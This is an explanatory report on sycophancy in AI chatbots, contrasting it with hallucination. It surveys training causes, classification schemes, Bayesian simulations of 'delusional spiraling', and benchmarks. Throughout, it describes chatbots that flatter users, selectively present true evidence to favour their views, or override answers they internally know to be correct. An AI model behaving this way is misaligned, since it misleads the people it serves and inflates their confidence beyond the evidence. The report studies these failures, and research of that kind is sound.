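# Sycophancy in AI Chatbots as a Risk to What People Believe, and How It Differs from Hallucination

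## What sycophancy and hallucination are, and how they differ

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. People consult them about health, money, politics and their own quarrels, and the answers can mislead them. Hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a moon assigned to the wrong planet. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's beliefs, wishes or self-image more than the evidence warrants. A sycophantic answer may or may not contain a falsehood, so researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is a kind of hallucination or a separate problem that affects people's beliefs differently.

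*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the older sense of "sycophancy" assumes a person who flatters for gain. Chatbots have no such motive that anyone can observe. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces their sycophancy to training data and design choices that favour agreement. An answer "to please the user" is therefore shorthand for an answer that leans towards what the user seems to want, whatever process produced it.

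### One question, four answers

Suppose a user has been taking a herbal supplement for anxiety, is fairly sure it works, and asks a chatbot whether it does. Suppose also that researchers have run ten sound trials of the supplement, and that three found a benefit and seven found none. The chatbot could answer in at least four ways.

| Answer | What the user reads | True? | Different for a user who doubts the supplement? |
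|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Three of ten trials found a benefit and seven did not, so the evidence leans against it | Yes | No |
| Invented trial | A large trial settled the matter last year (no such trial exists) | No | No |
| False reassurance | Strong clinical evidence supports it | No | Yes |
| One-sided selection | Accurate accounts of the three favourable trials, and nothing about the other seven | Yes | Yes |

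The invented trial is only hallucination, because the chatbot would have told a sceptic the same thing. One-sided selection, or presenting mainly the facts or arguments that favour the user's view, is only sycophancy. The false reassurance is both, and such cases are common enough to blur the terms. The review *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) notes that models often hallucinate to go along with a misleading prompt, and it cites work in which popular remedies for hallucination also reduced sycophancy in factual statements. One would expect this where the two overlap, but a remedy that works by removing false statements would not correct the one-sided selection, which contains none.

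### How to tell them apart

A checker can find a hallucination by comparing a model's statement with the facts. In *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) add a variant that the checker finds by comparing the output with the text the user supplied, as when a model asked for a story about a pirate and his parrot writes about a monkey. The checker doesn't need to know what the user believes in either case.

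Researchers can test for sycophancy by keeping the question and the evidence fixed, changing the user's stated view, and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) put each question to a model twice, once plainly and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. If a model misses 20 questions in 100 when the user offers no opinion and 35 when the user suggests a wrong answer, the extra 15 measure the user's influence, and the first 20 are ordinary error. In one-sided selection no answer is wrong, so researchers can instead ask the question as a believer, as a sceptic and as someone with no view, and compare which trials appear in the answers.

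A single false answer is usually not enough to show why a model gave it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that falsely says a supplement has strong evidence behind it. The model might lack accurate information and produce something plausible instead. It might have the mixed evidence available but agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it might be pursuing some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that it can advance by encouraging the user's good opinion of the supplement. The answer is the same in all three cases, so they can only be distinguished by comparing the model's answers across conditions or examining its internal workings.

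A chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer. If a user mentions two new trials, that is evidence, and the answer should change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging each change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A chatbot can reach a correct answer by accepting an unsupported claim, or a wrong one by following good evidence. By this standard, a bare "I'm fairly sure it works" should change the answer very little.

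An answer can also stay constant and still be sycophantic. A chatbot that praises every business plan would pass a test that varies the user's stated opinion, since it praises confident and diffident users alike. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) offer a rule that covers this case in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They require a cue from the user, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; a response that moves towards the cue; and a resulting loss of accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. For the last condition, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have given a materially different answer. Under this rule, warmth, sincere agreement and a polite version of the balanced answer are not sycophantic, but the one-sided selection is, even though it contains no factual errors. Somebody still has to decide what the honest adviser would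 have said, which is easy when there are ten trials to consult and much harder when the subject is a quarrel between sisters.

### Confidence and calibration

Much of the concern about sycophancy is about confidence, or how likely a person thinks their belief is to be correct. Researchers usually ask people to rate this from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely those ratings match how often people are right. For example, about 80% of the beliefs that a well-calibrated person rates at 80 are true.

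The supplement example shows how true statements can damage calibration. Suppose the user starts with a confidence of 60, or odds of 3 to 2 in favour, and that a trial finds a benefit 60 per cent of the time if a supplement works and 20 per cent if it does not. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds by three (60 divided by 20), and each unfavourable one halves them (40 divided by 80). The three favourable trials alone raise the odds to 81 to 2, a confidence of about 98. All ten trials together would have given odds of 81 to 256, a confidence of about 24.

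The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the assumption that the three trials are a fair sample of what researchers have found is wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that this assumption would mislead even an ideally rational reasoner, without any wishful thinking. The belief looks better supported than ever to the user, but it has become less justified in the sense that the gap between the user's confidence and the confidence that the whole evidence supports has grown from 36 points to 74. If a hundred people did the same with a hundred different supplements, each with this record of trials, all of them would be 98 per cent sure and about 24 would be right.

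An invented trial could raise a user's confidence just as much, but one search should reveal that it does not exist. A user who searches for the three real trials will find them, and may reasonably take that as a further reason to trust the answer. To discover the problem, they would have to look for trials that nobody had mentioned.

The damage occurs even if the belief is true. If an eleventh, much larger trial later showed that the supplement works, the user would have been right but still far surer than the evidence allowed at the time.

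### What agreement is worth

In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* (2026), the philosophers Eisikovits and Turner say sycophancy harms people's capacity to know things. They argue in part that people make bad decisions when they rely on pleasing information. For example, a general needs to know whether a division is ready to fight, and a patient needs to know what a procedure involves. That argument is true, but it applies equally to hallucination.

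Their better argument is that people lose the ability to spot their own weaknesses and blind spots if conversation partners keep telling them how smart and insightful they are. A false statement about a supplement leaves users wrong about that supplement, while steady agreement can leave them wrong about the quality of their own judgement, an error they carry into later questions on any subject.

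Agreement is evidence that a person is right only to the extent that they would not have received it if they were wrong. A colleague's "yes" is informative because the same colleague sometimes says "no". A chatbot that would support the supplement when talking to a believer and express doubts about it to a sceptic gives neither of them a reason to change their mind, even when one of them is right. In the terms used above, its agreement should multiply the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged. A user who becomes more confident because the chatbot agreed is treating a repetition of their own view as independent evidence.

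Eisikovits and Turner also describe how praise from a sycophant becomes suspect, as the flattered person starts to wonder whether their ideas can really be that brilliant. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because someone who wonders that has begun to discount the praise, which helps keep their confidence in line with the evidence. A suspicious user may stay well calibrated but lose the benefit of honest praise, which now sounds like flattery, while a trusting user enjoys the praise and becomes more confident than the evidence warrants. Only experiments can settle how many users fall into each group.

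Wording unwelcome information diplomatically is not sycophancy, as Eisikovits and Turner note, because the user still receives the information.

### How training can reward agreement

Chatbots learn much of their manner in a late stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare candidate answers, and a second program, the preference model, learns to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' judgments. If raters mark answers up for agreeing with them, even slightly and only some of the time, agreement raises the score and the adjustment favours it.

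In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that both people and preference models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user, according to a summary by Shapira and colleagues. They concluded that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

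Models presumably have some tendency toward sycophancy before they are trained on human feedback. Chen and colleagues describe slightly earlier tests by Perez and colleagues, which found that larger models were more sycophantic and that training on human feedback did not eliminate the tendency and sometimes made it worse. Eisikovits and Turner suggest that one source is the online writing models learn from, because people are often sycophantic with each other there.

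### Which behaviours count

So far this report has used "sycophancy" for endorsing a false claim, picking out convenient trials and praising a poor business plan, and researchers use the word at least that broadly. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours into a grid. One axis separates responses to the user's position (what they claim or think) from responses to the user as a person. The other separates explicit forms, such as open agreement or praise, from implicit ones, such as framing, omission or tone. The number in each cell is how many of the 70 papers dealt with it; a paper could count in several cells.

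| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error (44) | Adopts or endorses the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Praises or flatters the user's abilities, character or work (12) | Endorses the user's feelings whether or not they are warranted (11) |
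| Implicit | Carries on without correcting a mistaken premise (11) | **Selective evidence**, framing, hedging or omission that favours the user's leaning (16) | Defers to the user or lowers the standard (1) | Puts comfort first and avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

Selective evidence falls under opinions and values, in the cell with 16 papers, though this placement is a little loose. In their discussion, Ye and colleagues also describe the selective presentation of facts as an implicit form of sycophancy about checkable claims. The supplement example belongs there, since whether the supplement works is a factual question. Under either placement, far fewer papers deal with selective evidence than with the open endorsement of errors. The right-hand half of the grid largely corresponds to what other authors call social sycophancy, which is unwarranted approval of the user's conduct or self-image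 rather than agreement with a factual claim.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers in the field to rate 24 descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). While 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the researchers agreed much less about what it is. The group's average ratings ranked the behaviours very consistently, with a reliability of 0.96 where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18. A study that relies on one researcher's understanding of the word may therefore measure something that other researchers would not call sycophancy.

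The experts gave similar ratings to open agreement with the user's position (an average of 1.13) and implicit agreement (1.20), so most would recognise the one-sided selection as sycophantic. For behaviour towards the person, explicit forms averaged 1.15, but implicit ones, such as a deferential tone or withheld criticism, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The experts were more united on causes, and 88.7 per cent agreed that training on human preferences is the main one. The survey drew mostly on academics, two thirds of them in the United States, so it is weaker evidence of how people inside AI companies use the word.

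Sycophancy is a broad term, so benchmarks for it can measure different things. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks, one of which ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and the other as the least. Both could be right, because one measures how readily models give in to factual challenges and the other measures social approval.

### Rival classifications

Chen and colleagues' survey of AI safety calls sycophancy "a new form of hallucination", and the label fits their examples. In one, a user has heard that the sun goes round the Earth, and the model confirms it. In another, a user objects that penguins have wings, and the model withdraws its correct statement that they cannot fly. Each example ends in a false statement that a fact-check would catch. The label covers false reassurance but not a one-sided selection of true statements. Du and colleagues object that computer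 scientists often conflate sycophancy with hallucination in this way. They argue that a sycophantic answer may or may not be accurate, and that what defines it is its tendency to affirm the user.

The causes also typically look different. Chen and colleagues trace many hallucinations to errors and gaps in the training text, or to shortcuts, as when a model gives Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names often appear together. A sycophantic model may have the right answer available. *When the market asks no price*, an article on chatbots and mental health, reports work by Shiromani and colleagues in which models represented the correct answer internally but overrode it to agree with the user. This difference does not always hold, because Chen and colleagues also count as hallucination some failures to recall things that were in the training text.

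Deception is a broader category, which Shi and colleagues define as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not this is intended. They class most present-day sycophancy as deception that arises as a side effect of training. Their scheme distinguishes fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant truths) and "pragmatic distortion" (true statements that mislead by framing or emphasis). The one-sided selection fits naturally into this scheme. All 50 benchmarks they examined tested for fabrication, but only nine tested for omission and three touched on pragmatic distortion.

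But hallucination counts as deception under the same definition, so the label does not separate it from sycophancy. The finer categories partly separate them. Shi and colleagues assign factual claims about the world to hallucination, and they group tests of sycophancy with tests of how models report their own beliefs and uncertainty. However, selective evidence about the world falls in the same category as invented facts and differs from them only in mechanism. The definition also depends on the effect on the listener, and Ye and colleagues object that most studies of sycophancy do not measure this directly. It also fits poorly when the user is right. If selected evidence raises someone's confidence in a true belief about the supplement from 60 to 98, their certainty is unwarranted, but they hold no false belief about the supplement.

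Shapira and colleagues argue that models endorse users' false claims because of a fault in a useful process. Models revise their answers when they receive new information, and in this view they rely too heavily on what the user says. When the same false claims were attributed to experts, reference works and software tools, models accepted them more often than when they came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if models agree in order to win the user's approval. The researchers also took two smaller models and set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

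This is good evidence only about cases where a user endorses a wrong answer to a factual question. Approval training could still be the cause, since it could have led the model to give too much weight to what the user says. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces inflated feedback or social sycophancy, and their multiple-choice questions can't test for answers that are true but one-sided.

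Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophancy is a distinct risk because hallucinations introduce falsehoods, while sycophancy biases the sample of reality a person sees towards what they already believe. This distinction is too sharp for the false reassurance, which does both. It seems right for the one-sided selection, and it explains why checking facts is a poor defence. But an example with convenient numbers is not enough to support their claim, which has to hold over many exchanges for a reasoner who makes no mistakes with the evidence. They support it with a formal model.

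## Formal models of how agreement raises confidence

Batista and Griffiths model a rational reasoner as a Bayesian agent, who revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. Nobody reasons this way, but if agreement can mislead such an agent, then carelessness and vanity cannot fully explain why it misleads real people.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

The modelled exchange between user and chatbot has three steps. The user holds several hypotheses with different degrees of belief and names one at random in proportion to belief, so someone who is 70 per cent sure of a hypothesis names it seven times in ten. The chatbot then samples a piece of data as if the named hypothesis were true. Finally, the user updates their beliefs as though the data had come from the world.

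An honest chatbot would ignore what the user said and sample from the real process. Over many rounds, the user would come to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts that process. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the user's confidence in it would approach 100 per cent.

To see what the sycophantic chatbot does instead, write p(h) for the user's current belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) for the probability of seeing data d if h is true. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

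p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability that the user assigns to the data, which is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the hypotheses. The average new belief depends on how often the chatbot produces each d. The user names each hypothesis with probability p(h), and the chatbot then produces d with probability p(d | h), so the frequency of d is also p(d). This cancels the p(d) in Bayes' rule and leaves p(d | h) × p(h) summed over all possible data, which equals p(h). On average, then, the user's belief is the same after the exchange as before it, whichever hypothesis is true.

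In a simple example, a user is 50 per cent sure that a supplement works, and the data are reports from individual patients. If the supplement works, 60 per cent of reports are favourable; if it does not, 40 per cent are. A favourable report therefore multiplies the odds that it works by 3/2, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 2/3. In the first round the chatbot is equally likely to produce either kind, and the user's belief moves to 60 or 40 per cent. If it moves to 60, the user then names "it works" six times in ten, so the chance of a favourable report is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. The user's belief then rises to 69.2 per cent or returns to 50, and the average of these, weighted by their chances of 52 and 48 per cent, is still 60.

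Individual users don't stay near the average, though. Each report moves a user's confidence, and the moves become small only near 0 and 100 per cent. When favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by ten, the odds that the supplement works are (3/2)^10, or about 58 to 1, which is a confidence of 98 per cent. Users take a little under 50 rounds on average to reach a lead of ten in either direction. Half become 98 per cent confident that the supplement works and half that it does not, so the average confidence that it works is still 50 per cent.

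Users of the sycophantic chatbot are severely miscalibrated, since half of those who are 98 per cent sure are wrong. With an honest chatbot, only 1.7 per cent of users who reach a lead of ten would be on the wrong side, which matches their confidence of 98.3 per cent.

Average belief stays constant only if users name each hypothesis in proportion to their belief in it. If they always named the one they thought likelier, a user who was 60 per cent confident in a hypothesis would get a report favouring it 60 per cent of the time instead of 52, and average confidence would rise to 61.5 per cent. Most people presumably ask about the view they favour, so the derivation may understate how far their beliefs shift towards it.

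The model's weakness is that its sampling rule does not require the data to be true, so it does not isolate the biased selection that Batista and Griffiths say sets sycophancy apart from hallucination. A chatbot that samples "as if the supplement works" could be choosing among real patients or making them up, and the equations would be the same. In their rule-discovery experiment, however, the number sequences did all fit the true rule. Studying the effect of selection without falsehood requires a model that explicitly separates the two.

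### A hundred rounds of conversation

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user and a chatbot discussing a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts out giving each answer a 50 per cent chance of being true. In each round, the user states one answer as their opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5, and makes one claim to the user. The user then updates their belief.

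An impartial chatbot reports one of its two facts at random, while a sycophantic one makes whatever claim, true or false, will most raise the user's belief in the opinion they just stated. Suppose the two facts are a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction, and the user has said that vaccines seem dangerous. The impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either fact, but the sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study found a link. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot responds sycophantically in a given round. Chandra and colleagues varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting.

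The chatbot in this model supports whatever the user said last and has no goal of persuading them, so any lasting conviction comes from the feedback between the two. A delusional spiral is growing confidence in a false belief over such an exchange, and Chandra and colleagues call it catastrophic if the user's confidence ever reaches 99 per cent. With evidence of this strength, reaching that level takes twelve more claims for the false answer than for the true one.

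At first, the simulated user is naive and assumes the chatbot is impartial. When it is, the calculated share of users who reach the threshold stays below 0.8 per cent, however long they talk. The rate is significantly higher even at π = 0.1 and reaches one half at π = 1, where no information from the outside world enters the conversation and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, independently rebuilt the model with 50 rounds and found similar rates of delusion among naive users, 44.5 per cent at π = 0.8 and 50.6 per cent at π = 1.

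Chandra and colleagues then compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that hallucinates, making claims in a random direction whatever the user thinks. Random hallucination also made some users certain of the false answer, but sycophancy did this to significantly more of them at every rate above zero. At π = 1, the random claims are equivalent to coin tosses, and the chance that the false answer leads by twelve at some point in 100 tosses is about 23 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the sycophantic chatbot.

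The two chatbots state falsehoods about equally often. The random one is wrong half the time, while the sycophantic one is wrong 60 per cent of the time when the user holds the false view and 40 per cent when the user holds the true one. But the sycophantic chatbot's statements match the user's opinion more often than not. A user of the random chatbot who has drifted to 99 per cent confidence will probably drift back if the conversation goes on long enough, whereas a user of the sycophantic one will keep hearing mostly agreement.

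The strength of this trap depends on π. Someone nearly certain of the false answer states it in almost every round, and the chatbot then supports it with probability 0.4 + 0.6π, which exceeds one half when π is above 1/6. Below that rate, the facts that reach a deluded user will eventually correct the false belief, and above it they usually won't. The simulations hold π fixed for the whole conversation. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a later model by Gallacher lets the rate change with the user's satisfaction, and spirals then develop faster.

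### The factual sycophant

The results so far are perhaps unsurprising, since a chatbot that can invent evidence can convince a trusting user of anything. Chandra and colleagues also model a more interesting chatbot, the factual sycophant, which says only true things but picks those that best support the user's stated view. They intend it to represent a system that looks up its claims and cites sources, but that developers have still trained for approval.

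When the user's view is false, each fact supports it with probability 2/5, so an impartial chatbot shows a supporting fact 40 per cent of the time. The factual sycophant chooses from two facts and shows an opposing one only if both oppose the user, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. It shows a supporting fact the other 64 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives 84 per cent when the user's view is true. The table compares the four chatbots, with the last three at π = 1.

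| Chatbot | Supports the user when the view is false | Supports the user when the view is true | Net effect of 100 replies on a user who always states the false view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% | 20 facts towards the truth |
| Random hallucinator | 50% | 50% | None |
| Factual sycophant | 64% | 84% | 28 facts towards the false view |
| Fabricating sycophant | 100% | 100% | 100 claims towards the false view |

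After 100 replies containing 28 more facts for a false claim than against it, a user who started at even odds would put the odds at about 85,000 to 1 in favour of the claim, even though every reply was accurate. The impartial chatbot's 100 replies would bring the same user to about 3,300 to 1 against it.

Users in the model, however, start undecided. A user at 50 per cent states the true view half the time, and the factual sycophant then shows a fact against it only when both facts oppose it, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Averaged with the 64 per cent for when the user states the false view, this gives 40 per cent, the same as for the impartial chatbot. The selection does no net harm until the user leans towards the false answer, and the evidence starts to favour that answer only once belief in it passes about 71 per cent. A user starting at 50 per cent gets there after seeing three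 more misleading facts than facts favouring the truth. About 15 per cent of naive users would eventually reach 99 per cent confidence in the false answer, compared with 0.8 per cent for the impartial chatbot. The simulations also show spirals becoming more common as π rises, significantly so from π = 0.1, though they are rarer than with the chatbots that fabricate.

Chandra and colleagues gave the factual sycophant only two facts to choose from in each round, a limit they set for convenience. With five facts, it could support a false view 92 per cent of the time, and with ten, 99.4 per cent. On any broad subject, a chatbot has far more than ten true things it could mention. A rule against false statements would therefore restrain a sycophantic chatbot less than it restrains the simulated one, and the reported benefit of the rule is probably too high.

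### Users who suspect the chatbot

An obvious remedy is to warn people that a chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues model an informed user, who knows this but doesn't know how sycophantic the chatbot is. The user starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revises that estimate along with their belief about vaccines. They also know how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies.

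Suspicion made spirals much rarer at every rate. Informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was, and those who met a very sycophantic one mostly stayed near 50 per cent because they concluded that they could learn nothing from it. With a fabricating chatbot, spirals were still significantly more common than the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but they declined from about 0.6 upwards because constant agreement is easy to notice. When a chatbot agrees half the time, its sycophancy is harder to notice, and it gives enough real information for the user to keep listening.

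Selected truths misled informed users more than fabrications did. With the factual sycophant, spirals became more common as π increased and were significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Chandra and colleagues surmise that selecting truths leaves less statistical evidence of sycophancy than fabricating does, and the table supports this. When a user holds the false view, the fabricating sycophant agrees 100 per cent of the time and an impartial chatbot would agree 40 per cent of the time, a gap of 60 points. For the factual sycophant, the gap is 24 points.

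The informed user is harmed by not knowing how far to discount the chatbot's agreement. Suppose a user knew for certain that the chatbot always picked the more agreeable of two true facts. Agreement would then multiply the odds on the user's view by 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3, rather than the 1.5 for an impartial chatbot. Disagreement would mean that neither fact supported the user, and would multiply the odds by 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.44. This user would learn the truth slightly faster than from an impartial chatbot, because each reply carries information about both facts. The advantage disappears as the number of facts grows. With ten facts, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.006, so the user learns almost nothing except from the rare disagreement.

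Probability theory also limits how often informed users can become confident in a false answer. A reasoner whose assumptions are right is calibrated, so claims held with 99 per cent confidence are false about 1 per cent of the time. The informed user's assumptions are right on average across all the chatbots they think possible. So, averaged over every π from 0 to 1, no more than about one user in a hundred can ever reach 99 per cent confidence in the false answer, though the rate can be higher at some values of π. In Konigsberg's runs, which used a fabricating chatbot and 50 rounds, it stayed below 0.2 per cent throughout. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases can be small but reply that they matter at scale, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. Their point is fair, but the result is much weaker than the one for naive users, and the paper's title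 does not distinguish the two.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to a famous result in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the outcome honestly.

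Out of 100 defendants, the best investigation for the prosecutor flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. The judge's average belief in a defendant's guilt is still 30 per cent, because 60 cases are at 50 per cent and 40 are at zero.

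The example shows that a strategy can affect a listener's actions even when the listener knows the strategy. It is less useful for explaining overconfidence. The judge who convicts at 50 per cent knows that half of those convictions are wrong, so the judge's confidence matches the evidence. The prosecutor also has a fixed goal and a strategy that the judge knows completely, whereas the sycophantic chatbot has no goal and the user has to guess at π. The same constraint still applies to the chatbot, in that average belief cannot move if the listener understands the source. But a source can still change how often people act by spreading beliefs out around the average, because a person acts once belief crosses a threshold.

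Konigsberg extends the simulation to a third person, who talks to the user for ten rounds afterwards and assumes the user is an ordinary honest informant. When the chatbot was a full-time fabricating sycophant, this listener's belief in the truth ended 11.4 percentage points lower than when the chatbot was impartial. The gap was still 9.8 points for informed users, so Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not their friends.

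This overstates what the numbers mean. The baseline is a friend of someone who has spent 50 rounds learning the truth. An informed user who rightly ignores a worthless chatbot learns nothing to pass on, and a person who had never used a chatbot would do about as badly by this measure. The model shows a loss of knowledge that might have spread, which is a real harm, but it does not show a false belief spreading.

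### When users expect a slant

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) use a model to make nearly the opposite forecast. They developed it to explain their experiment, in which sycophantic advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together. They refer to this effect as convergence and to its reverse as divergence.

In the model, two users start on opposite sides of a question with a numerical answer. The chatbot has some honest evidence about the number but shifts its report towards each user's leaning by an amount called the slant. Users do not know the exact slant, but they know the average slant and subtract it from the chatbot's report.

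Suppose one user expects a fund to gain 10 per cent this year and another expects it to lose 10 per cent, so they are 20 points apart. The chatbot's evidence points to a gain of 2 per cent, but it shifts its answer 5 points towards each user's view, telling the optimist to expect a gain of 7 per cent and the pessimist a loss of 3. Both users know about this slant and correct for it, which gives them the honest figure of 2 per cent. If they then give their own view and the corrected advice equal weight, the optimist expects a gain of 6 per cent and the pessimist a loss of 4, which halves the gap to 10 points.

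Conlon and Schwardmann draw three predictions from the algebra. First, a chatbot that is more sycophantic than users expect produces less convergence. In the example, a slant of 9 would leave a final gap of 14. Second, if the slant matches what users expect on average, its size doesn't affect how far apart they end up. Third, naive users, who underestimate the slant, converge less than sophisticated ones. A pair who expected no slant would accept the 7 and the −3 without adjusting them and finish 15 points apart.

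The gap still shrinks, from 20 points to 15, so even naive users converge in this model, while in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues they split into opposing camps. They converge here because a forecast of 7 can please someone who expects 10 and still lower their expectation. In the simulations, every supporting fact pushes belief further in the same direction, and the chatbot has no message for telling users that they are right but too confident. The fund forecasts would diverge only if the slant that users fail to expect exceeded half of the initial gap, which here means more than 10 points. The forecast model probably fits questions of degree, such as "How much should I invest?", and the simulations probably fit yes-or-no questions, such as "Have I discovered a new law of physics?"

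Correcting for a slant also works only if some evidence remains once the slant is removed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the message always contains the honest evidence, and a user can recover it by subtracting the slant. But a chatbot that picks freely from a large stock of convenient facts sends almost the same message whatever the truth is. A user who discounted that message properly would keep their original belief, so two such users would not converge.

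Users in this model can also become overconfident as their estimates converge. Any message moves a user's estimate towards the other user's and makes them surer of it. If the naive pair kept asking and treated each answer as fresh evidence, one would settle on a gain of 7 and the other on a loss of 3. Their forecasts would be closer together than at the start, but each user would grow more certain of their own even though the two cannot both be right.

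### From simulated users to people

Chandra and colleagues' simulations of ideal reasoners don't establish an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, as they claim. The naive user in the simulations reasons perfectly from a false assumption, and a person who reasons worse may be safer. Someone who gives each fact half the weight it deserves needs about twice as many facts to reach 99 per cent confidence, and someone too stubborn to update at all can't spiral. Other failings make people more vulnerable. The simulated user receives independent facts, but a real chatbot can make one point in six different ways, and a person may count it six times. The simulations can't show which of these failings is more common.

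The simulated users also have no other source of information and never end the conversation. Suppose a convinced user comes across impartial facts elsewhere, each as strong as the chatbot's. Each outside fact moves the user towards the truth by 0.2 of a fact on average, while each reply from the full-time factual sycophant moves them away by 0.28. For their belief to hold steady, they would need 1.4 outside facts per reply, or five per reply from a fabricating sycophant. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines twice a year comes across that many without trying, but someone who talks to it for hours every day, and to few other people, may not.

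Users could also check the answers, but Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that this can backfire. In their model, an AI company gets no reward for agreement and only wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating how far its answers differ from what the user already thinks, since a better-informed AI would differ more. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving at least some answers towards the user's view, so that they are checked less. Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given and assume that users know the company's policy, so their model explains why sycophancy might arise, not how much confidence it produces. They also cite work by Gentzkow and colleagues that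 makes the naive user more believable. In that work, people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning come to trust like-minded sources too much, even if that reasoning is only slightly biased.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted models to real conversations instead of simulating them, using chat logs that contained many delusional messages. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. This supports the feedback loop that the simulations assume, but because delusions were common in the sample, it does not show how often the loop occurs in ordinary conversations.

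The simulations also need a realistic value for π. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70 per cent from tests by Fanous and colleagues. That range is well above the 1/6 threshold at which a fabricating sycophant can keep a convinced user deluded, and above the threshold of about 42 per cent for a factual sycophant. But Batista and Griffiths report from the same tests that models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7 per cent of cases, which is below both thresholds. Neither figure measures π, because the tests recorded whether a model gave in when a user disagreed with it on a medical or mathematical question, not how often a chatbot chooses convenient truths.

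## Tests of chatbots: do the two failures come apart?

The simulations assume a chatbot that has fair evidence but slants it towards the user's view. If real chatbots misled people only because they lacked knowledge, better-informed models would fix both hallucination and sycophancy, and there would be little reason to measure sycophancy separately. But it is easy to find models that answer plain questions well and then give way to the user. There is less evidence of the opposite pattern, in which a model resists users but invents facts.

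### A test with no user in it

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a typical test for hallucination. The testers put factual questions to a model and allow it to decline. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. A model that gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54 has a rate of 6 out of 60, or 10 per cent, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

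The questions in such a test don't include the user's opinion, and nobody objects to the answers. Two models that give identical answers therefore get the same score, even if one would abandon any of its answers at the first objection and the other would not. Harder questions would not reveal this difference, because the model would still have nobody to agree with.

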